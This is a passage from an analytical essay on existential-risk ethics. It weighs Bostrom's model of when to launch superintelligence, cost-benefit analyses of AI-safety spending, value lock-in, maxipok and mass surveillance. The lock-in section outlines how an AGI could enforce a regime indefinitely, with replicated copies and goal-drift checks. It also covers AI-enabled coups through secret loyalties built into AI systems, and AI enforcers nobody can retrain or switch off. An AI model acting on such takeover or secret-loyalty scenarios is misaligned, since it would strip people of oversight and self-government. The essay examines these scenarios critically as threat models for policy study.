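| Highest acceptable risk at launch | 69% | 32% | 10% | 1% |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, to 47.5% after the first year, launching today gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 8.8 years lowers the risk to 32% and raises life expectancy to about 774 years. After that, another year of safety work lowers life expectancy, because the deaths during that year outweigh the improved chance of success. Waiting 40 years would reduce the risk to about 6%, but 63% of the people alive today would have died by then, and life expectancy would be only about 507 years.

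Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable, and if progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

A 3% discount rate lengthens the wait in the same example from 8.8 to 15.3 years, because distant centuries of life then count for little. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 5.7 years. Adding diminishing returns raises it to about 9 years, with a risk at launch of about 31%. These refinements change the date by several years, but someone who accepted any of them would still launch at a risk most people would find horrifying.

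The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic model, with the same starting risk, a person with 10 years left should want to launch now, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait almost 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposing view that a life of about seventy years is already full and more years add little, which would favor the young and a later launch. He argues that people may tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

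He is probably right that healthy years stay valuable after seventy, but giving priority to the worst off can still favor delaying the launch. A five-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had a much shorter life than an 80-year-old who dies waiting for a successful one. If priority goes to those whose lives turn out worst, the child has the stronger claim.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety progress can speed up once a system is ready, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. The best plan in many of these models is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, with the length of the pause depending on test results. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by requiring a powerful control apparatus or becoming a permanent ban.

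### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of reckless advice. One of his complaints is that Bostrom's paper deals almost entirely with people's own wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. Many people want their grandchildren to have children, their language and music to survive, and humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are matched by young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this covers only living relatives, and no similar reason to hurry offsets people's concern for humanity's continuation.

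The effect of this concern depends on its strength. Suppose humanity is sure to continue without superintelligence, and people value its continuation as much as 40 more years of their own lives. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years after launch, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%, because the promised gain is so large. With a life expectancy of 60 years, it falls from 33% to 20%. If people value humanity's continuation a hundred times that much, the threshold is about 25% even with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A person-affecting view can include this concern because it is a preference of people who already exist.

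The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, provided survivors live equally long in both cases. Most people would call the certain death of 97% a massacre, but it would leave 240 million people alive. Anyone who cares about humanity's continuation therefore has a reason to think a 97% chance of extinction is even worse.

The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would give everyone vastly longer lives. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40, the threshold is 77%. If the chance is 1%, the threshold is still 25%. An unlikely but enormous benefit dominates the calculation, as it does in arguments about the distant future, so anyone who distrusts those arguments should distrust this one too. Ordinary medicine could also lengthen lives. Bostrom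 notes that if it were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait for a safer launch would harm people no more than a wait of under ten years does now.

Consent raises a different problem. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring agreement from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but that it is reasonable to ask for a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but the coin-flip example suggests that people are much more cautious with their lives than they would be if they only wanted to maximize their life expectancy.

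Bostrom has replied to critics online that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, if its assumptions are true. It doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He studies the person-affecting view as one component that a more plausible view might include, and doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. The paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

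Häggström calls this kind of disclaimer deniability. He thinks it lets Bostrom advance a bold conclusion and retreat to a modest one when challenged, and he fears what policymakers will do with the paper. His worry about misuse is reasonable, since 97% is easy to quote without its assumptions. But studying one component at a time is a normal way to do philosophy, and the title and abstract both state the restriction to existing people. The calculation is also useful because it shows that those who count only existing people can't simply assume that human survival comes first, since concern for existing people's lives could also support taking a risk.

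### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Most safety measures cost money but don't require a choice between launching superintelligence and forgoing it. Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government should spend to prevent catastrophes if it treats them the way it treats road accidents. They start from Toby Ord's estimates, which imply at least a 17% chance over the next hundred years that AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war kills at least five billion people. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

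They list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together these would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. US agencies value safety measures with a figure called the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. With the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million, the calculation runs as follows:

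- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The measures therefore pass the test without counting future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is over 20.

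The result depends on the package lowering the risk by 0.1 points, a figure that rests on their judgement and no direct evidence. On the cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test for living Americans if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points. Nearly all of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Their case for spending more on preventing catastrophes in general is therefore stronger than any conclusion about how effective spending on AI would be.

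"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that a policy based on standard cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the value of future lives. It would also be much easier for a democracy to accept, because it asks people to pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit Covid-19, which threatened to kill around 0.3% of people. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

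In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire output would achieve half of that reduction. A selfish population should then spend 15.8% of its output on AI safety every year for ten years, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%.

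Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of cases. In 33% of cases it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that spending is worthwhile. But they show that a government can justify spending a lot without considering future generations, provided the spending is effective.

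### How much risk prosperity is worth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining distance to it. If γ is 3, each doubling closes three-quarters of that distance.

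Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so they should keep using AI. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop when the loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from growth.

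With γ at 1, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and society has accepted a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. With γ at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and a risk of about 2%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, whichever value of γ is right, because the expected loss is 12% from the beginning.

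Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | 10% growth, and lifespans double | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, and lifespans double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
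| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, and much of economics assumes that γ is above 1. On that assumption, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify a far larger risk, because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. Someone who thinks γ is 2 and accepts the AI Impacts survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome should refuse AI that only brings 10% growth but accept AI that also doubles lifespans.

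This model includes people born later, with a discount, so it isn't purely person-affecting. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and admits that many people would see extinction as worse and accept less risk. Like Bostrom's results, the high figures depend on medical progress that nobody has yet seen.

### Why present interests don't give survival strict priority

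People alive today have good reasons to make sacrifices for protection against extinction, but how much they give up should depend on how much protection they get. The original inspectorate lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth about $100,000 to each American. If losing privacy and the freedom to dissent makes the rest of life 5% worse, that loss is equivalent to about $500,000 per person, so the inspectorate does more harm than good. A fund for AI safety research that achieved the same reduction for $10,000 per person would be well worth the money.

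Under strict priority, both measures would be obligatory. Launching a superintelligence would be forbidden if it added a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, even if everyone alive would gain 1,360 healthy years from the launch. Nobody who cared only about present people would forbid it on those terms.

The interests of people alive today, however, are a poor guide to how long a loss of liberty should last. Those people lose as much liberty under an inspectorate that closes when the last of them dies as under one that lasts forever. The difference affects only people who haven't been born, so a calculation that leaves them out gives no reason to prefer a temporary emergency power of that length to a permanent one.

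## Checking whether a safety measure fixes values permanently

Several researchers think AI could allow value lock-in, an event after which nobody can displace particular values, institutions or holders of power. No regime has lasted forever, because rulers die, their heirs want other things, subjects rebel and neighbours invade. A supporter of the inspectorate could therefore argue that people will eventually get rid of it, whatever its charter says, so it won't reduce all later value by 5%. That argument depends on the future resembling the past, so lock-in could make it wrong.

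Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the idea more carefully in *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people. Before a lock-in, powerful people or AIs might end up with any of many different values, but only a few of these remain likely afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that values can be locked in even if change is still possible. For example, a dictatorship is locked in if the dictator could free everyone but never will.

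### How a regime could outlast its founders

Following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, MacAskill describes how a dominant country or alliance could enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI power over the police and armed forces, including the power to stop anyone from building military AI that is loyal to something else.
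3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. From time to time it reloads the original AGI, to check that versions which have gone on learning still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such institutions could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

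This plan works only for people who have solved alignment, because they must be able to give an AI a goal and verify that the AI keeps it. Anyone who tries earlier is more likely to lose control to the AI than to rule through it. A fixed text also leaves much open to interpretation. The US Constitution has lasted for over two centuries, but courts, parties and a civil war have heavily shaped what it means in practice. An AI that keeps learning might come to understand a word like "liberty" differently, while the original version, if reloaded, might not understand the world it has to judge. These doubts make a perfectly static regime less plausible, but they are weaker evidence that people could escape a broadly tyrannical one.

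So far, death has limited how long any ruler can hold power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have trained an AGI to imitate him and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Human rulers might also live indefinitely because of the same medical progress that makes an early launch of superintelligence attractive to people alive today. If most new minds are AIs that somebody designs, even rulers who die could choose what their successors want. They could also design subjects who admire them, which would make spying on those subjects unnecessary.

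Space settlement could permanently fix the distribution of power, even without a dictator. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. Whoever arrived first could then keep the territory forever. This is the most speculative of the mechanisms, because nobody can test theories of interstellar war. Competition for nearer space is easier to foresee. In a podcast that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter announced in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, whether it could use that lead to lock rivals out, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear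 deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break deterrence but refrain from using it.

A small group might also seize power on Earth. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that overthrowing a government has always required many helpers, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the ministries running. AI could do their work. A head of state might deploy military robots that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. Power could also become concentrated without a deliberate plot. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers a world where AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks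 democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely extreme.

A safety measure can create the same opening. Suppose governments allow only one well-guarded project to build AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how that project might turn into a world government. By default, the project's governing board would decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. This would be much less likely if progress were slow or other countries could threaten the project's chip supply.

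None of these rulers would need permanent power at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for rulers who use each period in office to secure a longer one. Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance of losing power each decade. The chance of still ruling is about 35% after a century and one in 38,000 after a thousand years. But suppose each term is twice as long as the one before, and the ruler uses it to halve the risk of losing power during the next, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The chance of ruling forever is then about 81%. An emergency power that looks temporary can therefore become permanent.

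### Two effects of the same measure

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people do nothing, and K₀ the average value of the future if they avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities if they take the action. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term after it is the action's trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

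In the main example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. With K₀ set at 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net change is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the world government would do more harm than good.

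| Measure | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government, risk falls from 1% to 0% | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| World government, risk falls from 10% to 0% | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Inspectorate, risk falls from 10% to 9% | +0.01 | −0.0455 | −0.0355 |

This is the calculation behind the break-even loss, with the gain and the loss in separate columns. Under maxipok, only the gain counts, because losing 5% of the future's value isn't an existential catastrophe. Maxipok therefore favors the world government.

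MacAskill and Assadi's figure of 5% is illustrative, and the true figure could have the opposite sign. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers futures that almost nobody would choose but that competition brings about anyway, as it brought about the rise of agriculture. A world government is one of three conditions that could prevent this. Suppose that without one, competition has a 20% chance of halving the future's value. K₀ is then 0.9, and the same world government adds 0.01 × 0.9 + 1 × (0.95 − 0.9) = 0.059. Anyone using this to argue for world government should first consider Assadi's other two conditions, strong coordination among several powers and a strong advantage for defenders. Either might prevent the bad outcome without giving one body control of everything.

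### Must the future be very good or nearly worthless?

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns maxipok into the precise, testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any option close to the best overall must also be close to the best at preventing catastrophe. For example, an option that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

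MacAskill and Assadi argue that this would be true if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless, and nothing we did could lead to one in between. They call this condition Dichotomy. Bostrom had similarly said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

Maxipok is sure to give the right answer only if the good futures are very close in value. If every future without a catastrophe were worth between 99.5% and 100% of the best one, the world government could reduce the future's value by at most 0.5%. This is less than the 1% it gains, so maxipok would give the right answer. If the good futures ranged from 90% to 100%, the 5% loss would be possible and maxipok could go wrong. For a measure that removes less risk, the good futures would have to be even closer in value.

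One reason to expect this is moral convergence. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. A civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might then go on to achieve 90%.

One economic argument for convergence is that people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. With 500 units of wealth, they spend everything on themselves. With a million units, they spend 1,000 on themselves and 999,000 on doing good. If future people are enormously rich, almost all resources could go to doing good even if people's moral concern is weak.

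MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems the way people collect stamps. Some people may also sincerely believe that the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with temples to their god. An immortal dictator could find out what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. Moral views could plausibly converge in a free society where people keep arguing with each other, so the prospect of convergence is a poor reason to ignore the loss of such a society.

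Dichotomy might also hold if value had a fairly low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion very happy people who are free, at peace and living on a restored Earth. Most of us wouldn't give up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still. This suggests that the utopia has a large share of all possible value. If so, most civilizations that survive might end up close to the limit.

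The limit has to be in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it but high enough that we aren't near it already. A limit on total value also seems absurd because the happiness of ancient societies and distant aliens counts toward it, which makes today's decisions depend on how well they have fared.

Bad futures raise a worse problem. If a solar system were full of beings who live long lives in agony, ten times as many of them would seem far worse, perhaps ten times as bad. If so, a gamble between a hell ten times as large and a painless end to civilization is better than the original hell only if the painless end has a probability above 90%. (*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the condition as below 10%, which seems to be a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.) Value may therefore have an upper limit but no lower one. Futures could then be bad to any degree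 instead of clustering near 0, and making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could matter more than anything else.

MacAskill and Assadi go further. There are about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. Their argument assumes that a utopia in one of them would come close to the upper limit on value, while suffering adds up across all of them. A chance of more than one in 10<sup>22</sup> that everything goes as badly as possible would then make human survival bad on average. On this view, promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what supporters of maxipok want. They offer this as a reason to doubt that an upper limit on value can support maxipok. The argument is also fanatical, because a probability of one in 10<sup>22</sup> decides the result. Someone who refuses to let tiny chances of a vast future determine policy can reject this argument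 for the same reason.

Dichotomy could also hold if the best use of resources were vastly better than the other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium", and set the threshold at a thousand times the value of the other uses. Any future that didn't make valorium would then be nearly worthless compared with one that did.

The evidence on how much better the best experiences could be is thin and points both ways. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between ten years as good as your best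 moments so far and ten years containing three days of the best experience possible, with the rest neither good nor bad. Most people would probably take the ten good years, so they don't seem to believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their best moments so far. However, we didn't evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of far more happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right.

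### Shared resources and uncertainty

Even if one of these reasons for Dichotomy is sound, different groups may divide the universe's resources. If people who make valorium control 30% of the stars and everyone else wastes theirs, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value, which is neither very good nor nearly worthless. Giving better values slightly more influence when settlement begins would then improve the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

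This works best with few groups. If 10,000 groups each independently had a 30% chance of using their share well, the proportion used well would be between 29% and 31% about 97% of the time. Futures in which humanity survived would then be almost equally good, as maxipok requires. But the groups wouldn't be independent, because they would all inherit something from the society that sent them out. A permanent world government that lowered each group's chance from 30% to 25% would reduce the expected proportion used well by a sixth.

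The other argument is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose you give it a 50% chance. If it is true, the world government adds 0.01, and if it is false, the world government subtracts 0.04. On average, the world government subtracts 0.015. You would have to be more than 80% sure of Dichotomy to support the world government.

That assumes a good future is worth the same in both cases. If Dichotomy is true because the best uses of resources are so extraordinary, a good future might be worth ten times as much. The world government would then add 0.1 in that case and 0.03 on average. MacAskill and Assadi reply that philosophers have no agreed method for comparing value across moral theories. They add that there is always a less likely theory on which the best futures are worth thousands or billions of times more, so under this reasoning the least likely theories end up determining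 every decision.

### What maxipok's defenders can say

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can't be false. People should judge it by how often following it leads to good decisions, compared with other rules they could realistically follow. The world-government case shows that maxipok has exceptions, which Bostrom never denied. MacAskill and Assadi want people to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that do happen. They also want people to work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. They haven't shown that people who try to follow this advice would do better than people who follow maxipok. It is already hard to tell whether a policy makes extinction less likely, and nobody can measure a 0.1% change in the value of the whole future.

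Defenders can also argue that most real lock-ins would be terrible. If the wrong values became permanent, they might leave less than a tenth of the value that was possible, which would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Maxipok would then already require preventing most lock-ins. Suppose the world government has a one-in-18 chance of destroying 90% of the future's value and otherwise does no harm. The expected loss is again 5%, but the chance of catastrophe rises from 1% to about 5.6%, so maxipok rules out the world government. Maxipok leaves out the loss only when the harm is certain and mild. Anyone who uses maxipok to defend such a measure therefore has to say how likely the measure is to turn into something much worse.

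Another defence is that the United States, China and Russia might all agree to avoid things that could kill everyone, but are much less likely to agree on which values should last forever, or even on a procedure for choosing them. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online debate, one participant pointed out that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition than changing the long-term future does. MacAskill agreed, but saw this as a reason to work on changing the long-term future, because it is neglected. He argued that Americans would pay enormous sums to avoid extinction, whereas hardly anyone would pay to have distant resources used well.

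Another participant, Tyler John, described attempts to change the long-term future as long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values, while calling this view cynical and oversimplified. It is a fair warning about any group that wants to choose humanity's values, but it applies much less to people who want to postpone the choice. MacAskill and Assadi recommend delaying irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming territory in space. Rivals could agree to such delays without sharing any values.

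### Whether other effects wash out

Maxipok would also need little correction if the effects of everything short of a catastrophe eventually faded, so that after a million years it made no difference who had won a war or founded a world government. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised this worry in the same debate. He argued that extinction is permanent while values and institutions change, so the effects of improving them seem far more likely to fade. He accepted lock-in as the key exception. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. Neither offered a calculation, and it is hard to see what one could be based on.

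Even if Mogensen's worry is justified, it only supports maximizing the chance that a civilization of human origin survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi note that this rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, since an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run already believes that an event this century can make the distant future predictably worse. Someone with this view could reply that human societies differ less from each other than from a society of AIs. That may be true, but it only suggests a smaller loss, and a permanent loss of only 5% is enough to make the world government a mistake.

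The loss from human extinction may also be less permanent than it seems. Forethought's essay puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilization after us at more than 50%, if most other mammals survived. If no species did, MacAskill gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that it stays empty, so preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than it appears, provided the replacements were as good as we are. These are guesses, and Mogensen finds it plausible that human-like technological culture would be very unlikely to evolve again.

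### No expiry, no exit, no successor

In the world-government case the 5% loss is certain. Suppose instead that the loss has a probability s of becoming permanent, and that otherwise people dissolve the government once the danger has passed. If the future is long, a temporary loss hardly matters. The net change is then about 0.01 − 0.05s, so the world government is worth founding if s is below 20%. Nobody can calculate s exactly, but some features of a measure clearly raise it.

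The easiest thing to check is whether the measure expires. A power that ends unless somebody renews it is safer than one that continues until somebody repeals it. Forethought recommends that any international AGI project begin under an interim agreement, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. People would then settle the permanent terms after they had thought longer and had AGI to help them. Governments also began with an interim agreement for Intelsat, the satellite organization they founded in 1964. An expiry date isn't enough on its own, though. If each ten-year renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the measure still has a 59% chance of being in force after five renewals. The date also gives no protection if the people who hold the power control the renewal vote, or have become too powerful for others to stop before the date arrives.

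Exit is harder to judge from a legal text. A reviewer can ask who would have to obey an order to close the institution, and what would happen if they refused. Most human inspectors would stop working when their pay stopped, but an AI with the inspectorate's mission as its goal might continue. A world government would also leave people no foreign country to flee to, and no rival whose success might embarrass its leaders into changing. Dividing control among several governments helps, because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

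A safety measure that makes no provision for succession gives people with different values no lawful way to take over. Rulers who don't die are the obvious example, but well-meant rules can have the same effect. Forethought suggests giving each country in an AGI project a fixed share of the votes, so that no country can seize power by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. But as populations change, fixed shares could become very unfair, and the countries that benefit would have a strong incentive to keep them.

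An expiry date and a right to leave can make a measure less effective. Suppose they halve the world government's benefit, so that the risk of extinction falls only from 1% to 0.5%, but also cut the chance of a permanent loss to 5%. The net change is then about 0.005 − 0.0025, or +0.0025, compared with −0.04 for the permanent version. The weaker government is therefore better, although the stronger one ranks higher under both strict priority and maxipok.

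By definition, nobody can abolish the inspectorate, so it has no expiry and no exit. Its supporters could still provide for successors by letting elected parliaments appoint the inspectors and rewrite the search rules. If they gave enforcement to an AI that nobody could retrain or switch off, people should count the loss as permanent even if the charter had an expiry date.

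## Judging mass surveillance and world government as protection

Some dangers may be so great that only a very powerful and lasting system could stop them. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have just been lucky. Nobody can put a ball back into the urn once it has been drawn.

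Nuclear bombs turned out to be grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Any able science student could then destroy a city. In his optimistic scenario, many cities are lost, and governments ban glass and raid homes to enforce the ban. In his pessimistic scenario, society breaks down completely.

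### The hypothesis and its four kinds of danger

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose.
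- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Killing 15% of today's eight billion people would leave nearly seven billion survivors, so evidence for the hypothesis isn't evidence that extinction is likely. Bostrom mentions a version about existential catastrophe but deliberately chose a lower threshold, because even people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

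He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sketches how a black ball could stay hidden. On an imaginary planet, the air is carbon dioxide and the sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so someone who understood the chemistry could set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, and Earth may have no comparable hidden danger, but the inhabitants could have learned very little about their risk from their long safety record.

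Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| What goes wrong | Example | What might stabilize the world |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | Policing that stops attackers in advance, in every country |
| A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives | Global governance |
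| A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15°C or more | Global governance, sometimes with closer monitoring |
| Careful people go ahead with a technology whose danger they have missed | A physics experiment sets off a reaction that destroys the planet | Better risk assessment, and a way to restrain less careful rivals |

Mass surveillance is central only to the first row. Bostrom puts the race to build superintelligence in the second, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. Watching ordinary citizens does little to solve that problem. Bostrom suggests it could even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. AI belongs in the first row only when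 it helps ordinary people make weapons, for instance by designing a virus.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and governance

Bostrom also considers giving up technology and changing people's motives. Giving up technology would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Changing motives would help less than it seems. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, and the number who must succeed to devastate civilization is equally likely to be 1–10, 10–100, or 100–1,000. Halving the number of attackers removes only about 10% of the risk, because 500 are usually still enough. Bostrom estimates the reduction at 5–10%.

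That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and some dangers require both. If one person could release a plague that killed billions, a single country without proper controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares a state that refused such controls for the sake of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Effective global governance could force such a state to comply. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be enough.

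Bostrom illustrates really intensive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI interprets in real time. When the AI detects suspicious activity, it passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off their tags only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers.

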